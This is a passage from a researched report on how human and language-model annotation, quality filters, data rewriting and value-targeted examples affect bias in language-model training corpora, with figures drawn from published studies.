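Clustering saves labels because texts in the same cluster tend to get similar scores, especially further down the tree. The researchers needed scores for fewer than 10% of the texts. For the 5.85 billion documents in their version of FineWeb, this would cut the labelling cost at the medium price from $4.1 million to about $400,000, not counting clustering.

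They tested the method by training small models on 172 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering improved average results on eight benchmarks by a relative 1% to 5%. The method also beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier for the two smaller models and matched it for the largest, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two methods used quality scores from different language models.

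The method would need changes before it could find bias, because bias is much rarer than poor quality. Suppose 5% of documents are biased, and the program keeps any cluster in which at least 60% of documents are acceptable, which was the cut-off used with one of the quality prompts. A sample of 100 documents from the whole corpus would contain about 95 acceptable ones, so the program would keep the whole corpus and stop.

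A stricter cut-off would make the program search further down the tree, but small samples are a poor way to rule out rare biased texts. Even if none of 100 texts sampled from a cluster is biased, about 3% of the cluster could still be. The program also treats every text in a cluster alike, so if a racist essay and a history of racism end up in the same small cluster, it may delete or keep both.

### Are a model's labels neutral?

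When a language model does the annotating, its prompt still contains somebody's judgement about what to flag. Mendu and colleagues define toxic content in the "hate and violence" category as the promotion of racial hatred, endorsement of terrorism and targeted harassment. Their example is a page whose address includes the words "woke Britain look out". The page may well be hateful, but people with different politics would probably disagree about whether it belongs in that category. A model following the example could label thousands of similar pages the same way.

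Different models also apply the same prompt differently. With Mendu and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, compared with 55% for Gemini 2 Flash, 23% for Gemma 2 27B and 3% for a model derived from DeepSeek's R1. The researchers expected the other models to score lower because they had tuned the wording for GPT-4o. Outsiders therefore need to know both the prompt and the model to tell which texts a filter will remove.

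The newer models that Ceron and colleagues used made uneven errors too, missing more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones. A developer trying to balance political articles with these labels would start with a skewed count.

In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's labels change when the prompt gives it an identity. They had four models label 3,003 tweets and an existing dataset as hateful or not. One prompt began "You are an annotator with gender FEMALE", and others named a race, a religion or a disability. Each had a counterpart, such as "not female".

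Switching between an identity and its counterpart changed 1.7% to 12.4% of the labels, depending on the model, identity and dataset. With GPT-4o, changing "Muslim" to "not Muslim" altered 8.5% of the labels on the tweets. Some of these changes may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

The effect looks larger in the published accuracy figures. On the tweets, Llama-3.1 matched the human labels 55.2% of the time when prompted to answer as a Muslim annotator and 54.8% as a non-Muslim one. It matched them 80.6% of the time as an annotator with a mental disability and 80.0% as one with no disability. The gap of about 25 points between the religion prompts and the disability prompts means that at least a quarter of the labels must have changed. Mentioning religion seems to have mattered far more than whether the annotator was described as Muslim.

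These results don't show whether the models agreed with real Muslims or real people with disabilities, because the human labels came from three graduate students in speech-language pathology. A direct test would have members of each group label the same texts under the same guidelines, then compare how closely the model agrees with each group.

A slight lean can also have a bigger effect in a model than in a panel. In the earlier example of 1,000 borderline articles criticising each side, a panel of eleven slightly left-leaning annotators flagged 63% of the articles against the left and 37% of those against the right. A model with the same lean would give the label "biased" a probability of 55% for each article against the left and 45% for each article against the right. If the model always chooses the more probable label, it will flag all 1,000 articles against the left and none of those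 against the right.

Real articles differ, so the probabilities would vary and the split would be less extreme. A developer can also avoid the problem by recording the probabilities instead of only the labels. All 2,000 articles would then show up as borderline, and the developer could leave them in the corpus or send them to human annotators.

Models are easier to test for bias than human annotators. One test uses pairs of texts that differ only in the party they criticise. A human panel needs different people for each version, but a model starts afresh with every prompt, so a developer can test it on thousands of pairs at almost no cost. If the guidelines turn out to be unfair, the model can relabel a million documents for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

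### An early failure with community knowledge

Models may do worse when a task depends on what a particular community has experienced. In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) asked 203 Jewish people, most of them white Americans, about stereotypes they had encountered. Human annotators turned the written answers into an antisemitism benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that test whether a model favours a stereotype. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 do the same job and redo an earlier benchmark based on a survey of LGBTQ+ people.

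Fewer than half of the stereotypes GPT-3.5 extracted from each survey were correct and ready to use. Nearly 20% of those from the Jewish survey, and more than 30% of those from the LGBTQ+ survey, did not appear in the answer they supposedly came from. The model often defaulted to a few familiar stereotypes, such as greed. It also reversed the meaning of some answers. Several lesbians had described being catcalled or treated as sexual objects, and GPT-3.5 turned this into claims that lesbians do these things to others.

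The two versions of the LGBTQ+ benchmark also gave quite different results for which models were biased. Across 20 models, scores on the human version explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the GPT-3.5 version, compared with 73% for antisemitism.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these error rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Extracting stereotypes from a survey is also harder than deciding whether a page is hateful. The researchers asked the model for as many stereotypes as people had found in each answer, which may have led it to produce false ones.

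The tests of newer models described so far don't show whether the problem has gone away, because none of the researchers asked the people a text was about whether the model had understood it. Mendu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with in-house experts, the Apertus team used volunteers, and Ceron and colleagues relied on a student and one of the paper's authors.

### When models choose their successors' training data

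If developers use one model's labels to select training data for a new model, any bias in the labels can affect the new model. A developer may later use that model to label the next corpus.

The lean does not automatically grow each time a model filters a new corpus. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of the text from one political side and 5% from the other. If the two sides start out equal, the filtered corpus has 0.90 / 0.95, or about 95%, as much text from the first side as from the second. If the next developer returns to the original web pages and uses a model with the same lean, the ratio is again about 95%.

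The imbalance would grow if the new model became more likely to flag text from the first side because it had read less of it. If the new model's error rates were 15% and 5%, for instance, the ratio would fall to 89%. The imbalance could also grow if models wrote more of the web, because the next crawl would then start with an imbalance. Both effects are plausible, but their sizes are unclear.

Selecting training text with a model may also pass on traits that no annotator would notice, as in the subliminal learning method that picks examples a biased model agrees with. But a filter trained on a model's labels usually keeps far more of the text than that method does, and the labeling model may have little in common with the model trained on the filtered text.

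Circularity is a more immediate problem in testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a quality classifier that Reflection trained on several hundred thousand labels from a language model. On fresh web pages labelled by the same model, the classifier scored a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one 95% of the time. On a small set of pages that people had selected, the figure was 91%. The second set was deliberately tricky, which may explain the gap, but only that test could have revealed a mistake that the language model and the classifier shared.

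A random sample of human labels is a better check on a language model's annotations. Prediction-powered inference can use that sample to correct the model's estimate of how common bias is, provided the human labels are right.

### Are human labels a good yardstick?

Agreement with people may not be a useful goal for quality filtering. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large comparison of methods for building training corpora, sixteen AI graduate students and professors judged whether each of 499 random web documents was worth including in a training corpus. Three people judged each document. Two people judging the same document agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

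The researchers then compared a range of filters. They measured how well each filter's scores separated the documents that most annotators liked from the rest, and they trained a model with about a billion parameters on the text each filter selected. If human judgement were a good guide, the filters that agreed most with the annotators should have produced the best models.

Filters that agreed more with human judgments of quality didn't reliably produce better models. The simple word-based filters that produced the best and worst models both ranked a good document above a bad one about 73% of the time. A filter that asked a language model about each document was right about 82% of the time, but the model trained on its selection scored only 28.5% on a core set of tests, while models trained on the selections of several simple filters scored more than 31%. Using only the 281 documents on which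 annotators were unanimous, the researchers also found little or no relationship between agreement with annotators and model performance on most individual tasks.

They suggest that people may choose text that is too uniform. However, nobody trained a model on documents the annotators picked, because 499 documents are far too few. The result shows only that agreement with these 16 people was a poor way to choose among these filters.

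*Beam Model Technical Report* also warns that agreement with human judgement "does not necessarily predict" how efficiently a model learns. In Reflection's own test, though, the company's new classifier both agreed best with the hand-picked labels and produced the best training data. On general web text, a baseline model using the older classifier from *DataComp-LM* would have needed 35% more computing power to do as well. One possible reason for the different result is that Reflection chose pages with clear-cut answers, while the 16 annotators judged random ones.

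These findings concern quality, not bias. Developers can check a judgement about quality, such as whether a page will help a model answer science questions, by training a model and giving it a test with known answers. They have no comparable way to prove that a passage is or isn't prejudiced. Researchers can test whether a trained model favours a stereotype, but people still have to decide which statements count as stereotypes and what a fair answer would be. What counts as biased depends partly on human judgement, so a filter that ignores that judgement may be measuring something other than bias.

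The human scores used to check language models are still imprecise. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), which uses language models to filter text in many languages, also had people score documents for comparison. The highest and lowest scores were at most one point apart for just over 60% of documents, and at most two points apart for 86%. The paper describes this as high consistency. But if a filter keeps everything above a certain score, a two-point gap between annotators can easily decide whether a document stays.

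### Annotators who secretly use a model

Human labels are useful for checking a model only if people produced them. An annotator who earns 45 cents a label could have the medium model in the table produce it for less than a tenth of a cent. Short time limits add to the temptation, and many American data workers said theirs were too short to do the job accurately.

Copied labels make a project look better than it is by inflating agreement between annotators. In the earlier example, two annotators agreed on 85% of documents, with a kappa of 0.46. If each of them copied the same model's answers for a random 40% of documents, they would both copy on 16% of documents and agree on all of those. Assuming the model agrees with each person as often as they agree with each other, overall agreement would rise to 87% and kappa to 0.55, and if both copied every answer, kappa would be 1.

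The damage is greater when the developer uses the labels to correct a classifier. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, a classifier flagged 6.5% of a random sample and honest annotators flagged 5%, which lowered the estimate for the corpus from 6% to 4.5%. If a random 40% of the human labels really came from a model that gives the same answers as the classifier, the "human" share would rise to 5.6%:

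0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 6.5% = 5.6%

The classifier's rate in the sample is now only 0.9 points higher than the annotators', and the corrected estimate becomes 5.1%. This estimate is worse, but its margin of error shrinks from 0.69 to 0.54 points because the labels disagree less often.

Hiring more annotators won't help if they use the same model. A developer can look for labels that arrive faster than anyone could have read the text, or plant documents that popular models tend to get wrong, such as news reports that quote hateful statements. An annotator who repeatedly makes a model's mistakes on these documents, but not other mistakes, is probably copying its labels. Employing annotators in-house, as Mendu and colleagues did, makes copying easier to prevent but limits how many people a developer can hire.

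## Is human effort better spent on choosing sources or writing examples?

At 238 words a minute, people could read about 143 million words in 10,000 hours, or 0.0008% of the text on which Reflection trained Beam. Classifiers and language models can apply people's labels to more text, but they also repeat the errors in those labels. People can also influence a model without labelling any documents, by choosing where its text comes from, showing a program how to rewrite that text, or writing new text themselves.

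### Asking communities for sources

BigScience, a research project with more than a thousand participants, began in 2021 and built its own corpus for the multilingual model BLOOM. The corpus contains 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*).

The project ran hackathons with local groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Participants listed 252 sources and separately proposed 456 websites to widen the corpus's geographical range. The project looked up 614 web domains in Common Crawl's archive rather than crawling the sites itself. It found nothing for 48 of them, and later dropped any that yielded less than 2 megabytes of clean text. This process produced only 147 datasets. The 2-megabyte minimum, equal to more than 300,000 English words, probably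 removed many small local sites, which may have been the ones a crawl was most likely to underrepresent.

People also inspected the text without reading all of it, using a purpose-built tool that showed what each cleaning step would change or delete. Native speakers helped choose the steps for each dataset.

Sources chosen by the community supplied 62% of the corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text from Common Crawl. BigScience added it partly because the chosen sources provided only about two-thirds of the text it needed, and partly to keep BLOOM comparable with earlier models. It used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which native speakers could set the filters' thresholds. The share of documents removed ranged from 5% in Basque to 49% in Bengali. Native speakers also wrote the lists of flagged words, with instructions to target pornographic spam rather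 than sexual terms in general. That should have avoided some of the damage done by C4's blocklist, which removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people.

Nominating a source takes far less time than reading it. Without code and OSCAR, the corpus has roughly 730 gigabytes of text, or about a gigabyte for each of the 708 nominations. One person would need nearly six working years to read a gigabyte of English.

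Nominations can't produce text that doesn't exist, however. English makes up 30% of ROOTS, whereas *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) puts its share of GPT-3's training data at 93%. But ROOTS has only 0.4 gigabytes of text in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa, about 0.03% of its natural-language text, even though an African language community helped with the search. It has 18 gigabytes in Indonesian alone.

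It is unclear whether this effort made BLOOM less biased. Laurençon and colleagues describe the corpus but don't test the model for bias. Testing BLOOM alone wouldn't settle the question, because it learned from both the chosen sources and the crawl. A fair test would require training two models of the same size, one on the chosen sources and one on the crawl, with the same mix of languages.

### Choosing a few trusted texts

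Quality filters also rely on people to choose sources, but a few people choose the trusted texts once, and a classifier applies their choice to billions of documents.

GPT-3's filter is the best-studied example. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They trained a classifier to distinguish trusted text from Common Crawl, using 240 million words of each. The trusted text came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users linked to.

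The people behind those texts are unrepresentative of the public. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 figures in which 71% of Reddit users were male, 43% were liberal and 19% were conservative. In the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common domains were large British and American news outlets.

To see whose writing the filter would favour, Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools by the estimated probability that each article was "high quality". They then examined how the newspapers' average scores varied with each characteristic of the school and its area, holding the others constant.

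| Difference between schools | Change in average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| Share of adults with a degree 40 points higher | +2.4 |
| Home values doubled | +1.0 |
| Number of students doubled | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and another is in an entirely rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. If they are otherwise alike, their scores would differ by about 12 points. Still, all the measured factors together explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

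The subject of an article mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A student's first-person article about the school canteen is therefore likely to score well below an equally well-written one about the presidential election.

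The filter's scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. In English exams taken by foreign students, the question an essay answered predicted its filter score much better than the examiners' marks did.

School newspapers are a narrow test. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of writers, using 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. It uses these pages to identify each site's topic, location and, for individuals, occupation, then runs ten filters on another page from the same site. For most of the filters, it reports which groups would lose the largest share of their pages if a developer removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, and which would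 keep the largest share if only the highest-scoring tenth remained. A filter that treated every occupation alike would give 10% in both columns of this table.

| Trusted text | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Correspondents (38%) | Home inspectors (33%) |
| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers (43%) | Home inspectors (31%) |
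| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents (32%) | Quilters (25%) |
| Wikipedia only | Laureates (35%) | Wedding planners (21%) |

Some of these pages are probably advertisements that few people would miss. But the pattern follows the trusted texts closely. Reddit users link to pages about software, and Wikipedia has many articles about prizewinners. Lucy and colleagues also found that less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. A country's wealth had no significant effect, and individuals generally scored higher than organisations, contrary to what the researchers expected.

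The scoring method can also change the result, even when the trusted texts stay the same. Lucy and colleagues also tried a filter that scores pages by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts them. Its average scores for 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier.

One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a site in East Asia as one from a site in Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages also contained text in a local language, and others contained local names that the filter misidentified as another language. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, so the combined effect of a real pipeline could be larger or smaller. They didn't look at race or gender.

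### Rewriting the text

Counterfactual augmentation changes who appears in a text and leaves the rest alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 engineers' biographies, 850 were of men and 150 of women. If a program adds a copy of each biography with the sex swapped, the corpus will have 1,000 biographies of each sex, and "he" and "she" will be equally likely after "the engineer said that".

The simplest programs swap words using a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she". But "her" sometimes corresponds to "him" and sometimes to "his", so a program that always picks "him" will produce errors such as "I recently changed him schedule". Race is even harder to swap because words like "white" also describe the colors of objects, so a program that replaces "white" with "Asian" can turn "a white shirt" into "an Asian shirt".

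Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, used human-written examples to show a model how to properly rewrite a passage for a different demographic group. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced PANDA, a set of 98,583 passages, each paired with a rewritten version. One worker marked words that revealed a person's gender, race or age, another recorded which group each word referred to, and a third rewrote the passage for a different group. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender.

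Qian and colleagues don't give the total cost. If the three steps took five minutes per passage, which is a guess, the work took about 8,200 hours and cost $123,000 at $15 an hour. They found it too expensive to have people search the whole training corpus for passages to change, so they trained a language model on the human rewrites to do the rewriting, then ran it on 160 gigabytes of text.

Even people found the task hard. Four experts checked 300 of the rewrites and found that 26% were incomplete or incorrect, often because the worker missed a pronoun. Another 45% changed a fact about the world, although the method makes many such changes unavoidable. In one passage, Queen Victoria became King Victor. The researchers also removed 43 offensive rewrites, such as one that changed "white supremacy" to "cherokee supremacy".

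They then trained FairBERTa on the rewritten text and compared it with RoBERTa, a model of the same design trained on the original text. They ran this comparison with a 16-gigabyte corpus and again with the full 160 gigabytes.

| Measure of bias | 16 GB, original | 16 GB, rewritten | 160 GB, original | 160 GB, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association tests that found significant bias | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
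| Pairs of descriptions treated differently: gender | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| Same, race | 27.3% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| Same, age | 42.9% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| Stereotyped sentence preferred (ideal is 50%): gender | 52.3% | 51.9% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Same, race | 55.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 57.6% |
| Same, age | 50.6% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 63.2% |

Rewriting improved five of the seven measures at each size, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary language tasks. It helped most consistently with gender, which also had the most human examples. The results for race and age are mixed, and those from different tests of the same model sometimes conflict. The comparison at 160 gigabytes is also less controlled, because the researchers used the published RoBERTa instead of training their own.

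It is unclear what gender balance the rewriting produced. Qian and colleagues replaced passages instead of adding copies, so that the corpus stayed the same size. Their procedure sorts people into men, women and "non-binary/underspecified", and changes a person's gender to one of the other two categories at random. If each of the 1,000 biographies mentioned only one person and the program changed only gender, the 850 men would become about 425 women and 425 people in the third category, and the 150 women would become about 75 men and 75 people in the third category. The new corpus would then be about as lopsided toward women as the original was toward men, with 425 women and 75 men. Real passages often mention several people, and the program changes only one of them, so the actual shift would have been smaller.

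The method also weakens every link between a group and a subject, whether or not the link is a stereotype. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some people would want to keep certain associations, but they leave that choice for later work. The project also adopted choices made elsewhere, such as the racial categories of the US census, which classes Arab Americans as white.

### Writing 80 examples

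People can also write text that shows a model how to behave. At OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) changed GPT-3's behaviour with 80 questions and answers, as they report in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. The answers were between 40 and 340 words long. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior*, the whole set was about 120 kilobytes, or about one five-millionth of the 570 gigabytes of text used for GPT-3's original training.

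The researchers themselves chose the values. They selected eight sensitive subjects, including health, injustice and terrorism, and wrote a position on each, drawing on American law and international human rights. On beauty, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. On politics, it should be nonpartisan unless human rights, the law or democratic processes are at stake. A professional writer then wrote the answers, and the researchers checked them.

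Seventy of the questions were on broad topics such as science, history and housing policy. The other ten were on subjects the model had done badly on in early tests. The researchers tuned eight sizes of GPT-3 on the set, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also tuned control models on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia, to check whether good writing alone made the difference.

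To test the models, the researchers wrote 40 new questions and collected three answers to each from every model. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. After tuning, the largest model's average rose from 2.86 to 3.93 on questions about abuse and violence, and from 3.20 to 4.56 on questions about health. The tuned models did better in all eight categories, and larger models improved more.

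The model seems to have generalised from the 80 examples, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among them. It also kept most of its other abilities, with accuracy within one percentage point of the original model's on 12 of 18 standard tests.

The tuned models had better average ratings but still gave some bad answers. Solaiman and Dennison reprint one they picked because its rating was close to the tuned model's average on abuse. The answer recognises that a child is describing sexual abuse and suggests people to tell, but it also says the child should be grateful to have a choice. Some stereotypes also remained. When the researchers had the models complete sentences about Muslims, the word most associated with them in the smallest tuned model was "terrorism".

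The ratings measure how well answers agree with the researchers' positions, not how neutral they are. One test question was whether two men should be allowed to marry, and the researchers' relevant position was to oppose discrimination against social groups. A religious conservative could reasonably feel that a highly rated answer took the other side. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect an American outlook and argue that having no position is also a position.

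GPT-3 wasn't neutral before the tuning either. When Johnson and colleagues gave it texts from several countries, its output sometimes replaced the values in the original with ones closer to dominant American opinion. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Without tuning, the model would still have favoured the outlook of the people who wrote most of its training data.

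### Adding values during pretraining

PALMS added its examples after pretraining, which is still when developers usually give a model its values. More recent projects have tried to instil values during pretraining, for instance by rewriting harmful documents or adding text that explains the reasons for good behaviour. Synthetic Persona Pretraining (Minder et al., 2026) inserted short comments into the training documents themselves.

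The method starts with a constitution, a set of numbered principles. A language model reads a document up to a random point and writes a brief first-person reaction based on those principles. The reaction is inserted at that point, after a marker that signals a change of speaker. The researchers then train a new model on both the documents and the reactions, and tune it on 300,000 conversations in which an assistant answers in the same voice.

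The researchers added comments to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Half of the annotated text came from documents that the SafeLM harm classifier had scored at 3 or more out of 5, and the other half was randomly selected benign text. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.5% of the training text. At five minutes per comment, writing them by hand would have taken 2,100 working years. A model wrote them instead, while people reviewed samples and helped the researchers choose and instruct the model.

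The team compared 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same 500 billion tokens, with or without comments, and then tuned in the same way. The models that saw comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution more closely. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, they also chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often. With a smaller model and less training, the difference was only 2 points. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining didn't help with the dilemmas, but it did make the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

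These results are compatible with PALMS, where 80 examples at the end of training made a large difference, because late examples can work well even if early ones add something more. Solaiman and Dennison compared tuned models with untuned ones, while Minder and colleagues tuned all their models and measured what the earlier comments added.

One experiment suggests that the early comments had an effect of their own. The researchers removed every example that cited a particular principle from the tuning data. The model that had seen comments throughout pretraining still cited that principle 21% as often, on average, as it did when tuned on all the examples. A model pretrained without the comments never cited it.

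The gains partly survived further training. Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry lessons. All of them became worse at following the constitution and at the dilemmas, but those trained with comments from the start still did better than the rest. Resistance to harmful requests was more fragile. The success rate of one set of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry lessons brought the rate back to about 2%. The researchers haven't tested whether the gains survive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. This is an important gap because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

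The study measured general values, such as honesty and avoiding harm, and didn't test for stereotypes about particular groups. It also used multiple-choice questions, because small models often don't give a clear answer when they write freely. The method might reduce social bias if the constitution addressed it, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Comparing the strategies

The times for PANDA and PALMS in this table are rough guesses. The PALMS figure is based on an assumed writing speed of 250 finished words an hour and excludes planning and testing.

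| Strategy | Human time | Text affected | Whose values enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community sources (ROOTS) | Spread over about a year and many volunteers | 62% of the corpus, plus filter settings for the rest | Communities that took part |
| Trusted texts | Very little for the choice itself | Every web document that the filter scores | Wikipedia editors, publishers, Reddit users |
| Rewriting (PANDA) | About 8,200 hours | Passages that reveal gender, race or age | Researchers who chose the categories, and crowdworkers |
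| Examples (PALMS) | About 80 hours of writing | None of the pretraining corpus | Two researchers and a writer |
| Comments (Synthetic Persona Pretraining) | Writing principles and reviewing samples | About 10% of documents | Authors of the constitution, and the model that wrote the comments |

Writing examples looks like the best use of a small budget for changing how a model answers. PALMS showed a clear improvement from a set of texts that one person could write in a few weeks. No comparable result shows that choosing sources by hand makes a model less biased, although few developers have tried it on the scale of ROOTS.

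Examples are much less useful when the corpus lacks the necessary information. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that their 80 texts worked by drawing on similar material already in GPT-3's training data, and they warn that the method may do worse for cultures with little text in the corpus. A model trained on almost no Bambara text can't learn much about life in Mali from a few dozen example answers. In that case, a developer should use people's time to find sources, or pay for new writing where none exist.

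The strategies also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Nobody could review every page that a community's nominations bring in, but a person could read the whole PALMS set in about an hour and a half and object to particular sentences. However, OpenAI kept the 70 broad questions and their answers private under its data policy.

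## Does removing what annotators flag make the model less biased?

A filter can remove exactly the text it targets without reducing the trained model's bias. To test for this, researchers train models on a corpus with and without the flagged text and compare how the models behave.

Nearly all of these experiments used a classifier or a word list to flag text, because annotators could not have read enough of it. The classifiers learned from human labels, but they are a rough substitute for human readers. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the two annotators would have kept 88.5% of what common filters flagged.

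### Removing toxic sentences from a small corpus

The most direct test is the 2026 study in which Trhlik and colleagues trained small models on different versions of their 100-million-word corpus. Their classifiers labelled 3.39% of the original sentences toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed that the vast majority were toxic.

Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with two benchmarks and averaged the scores. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to two nearly identical sentences, one of them stereotyped. StereoSet is similar but adds an unrelated option to check basic comprehension. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability than the alternative, so 50 counts as unbiased. They measured ability with tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

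| Change to the corpus | Measured bias | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Fell less than with toxic ones | Slightly lower |
| Have a language model rewrite the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Add gender-swapped copies of sentences | Clearly lower | Slower to improve, then almost the same |
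| Swap references to gender and race at random | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly higher |

The second row is an important control because anything that makes a model worse at language may also make it look less biased. Ability and measured bias had a correlation of 0.83 across the nine small models compared, and 0.75 across 16 standard models. Deleting harmless sentences hurt ability about as much as deleting toxic ones, but it didn't reduce bias as much, so the content of the toxic sentences must have mattered.

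Rewriting helped surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model, Llama 3.3, may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. Another possible explanation is that the prompt asked the model to make each sentence non-toxic "without changing its meaning", so a prejudiced sentence could become polite and still express the same prejudice.

The random swapping in the last row changed gender in 79.0% of the passages and race in only 5.9%, for a total of 84.9%. The averaged bias score can't show whether racial bias fell along with gender bias.

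The size of these effects is hard to judge because the researchers published them only as graphs. They reported repeat runs, with different random starting points, only for the gender-swapped corpus. Those runs gave similar results, so the other differences are less likely to be noise, but they still could be.

### Do small models predict large ones?

Training one of these models took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Trhlik and colleagues argue that researchers can therefore test changes to a corpus on small models first, and offer two kinds of evidence.

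When several existing debiasing methods were applied to BERT and to a small model, the changes in bias and ability had a correlation of 0.981 between the two models. This correlation was calculated by weighting the measurements so that the models agreed as closely as possible, and there were only about eight variants of the debiasing methods, so some of the agreement would arise by chance. A second small model, trained for much longer, had a correlation of 0.796 with BERT. All of these debiasing methods work on a model that has already been trained, so the result provides little evidence about filtering a corpus.

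The other evidence is more relevant. In 2022, Qian and colleagues found that randomly swapping gender and race reduced bias in RoBERTa, a larger model. The small model reproduced the main trends with about 800 times less computation.

Neither comparison used models trained at the scale of current ones. BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens, while the Beam model was trained on 23.8 trillion. BERT and the small models also fill in missing words, whereas chatbots write whole answers. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using their method only for exploration and confirming promising results on larger models.

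### What earlier filters cost

Experiments with larger models had already shown that filtering for toxicity has side effects. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on Google's C4 corpus. They scored every document for toxicity with Perspective and removed those above one of three thresholds. They tested each model by generating 25 continuations of each prompt and counting the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

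The last two columns show the model's loss, which is the average penalty on the actual next token. A higher loss means the model is worse at predicting the text.

| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Toxic continuation after a toxic prompt | Toxic continuation after a harmless prompt | Loss on the least toxic documents | Loss on the most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
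| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering made the models write less toxic text, and human raters agreed. But the strictest filter also made the model about as poor at predicting C4 as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

The filter was meant to reduce harm, but it raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering introduced a gender gap by raising the loss more on sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, although the unfiltered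 model was already much worse at predicting African American English (5.53 against 4.77).

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern. They started with OpenAI's already trained GPT-2, rather than filtering a training corpus, and tried four ways of making its output less toxic. One of the four is unusually close to removing what annotators flag. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on news comments that annotators had judged non-toxic, leaving out comments that 10% to 50% of annotators had called toxic.

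The researchers measured perplexity, which rises with the loss and is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point. One method, which steers the model while it writes, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With another method, whose strength could be varied, that ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting.

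Crowdworkers also compared the models' writing with GPT-2's. After prompts in African American English, every detoxified model was more likely to change the subject. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the toxicity labels, in which the dialect and mentions of minorities are correlated with toxicity.

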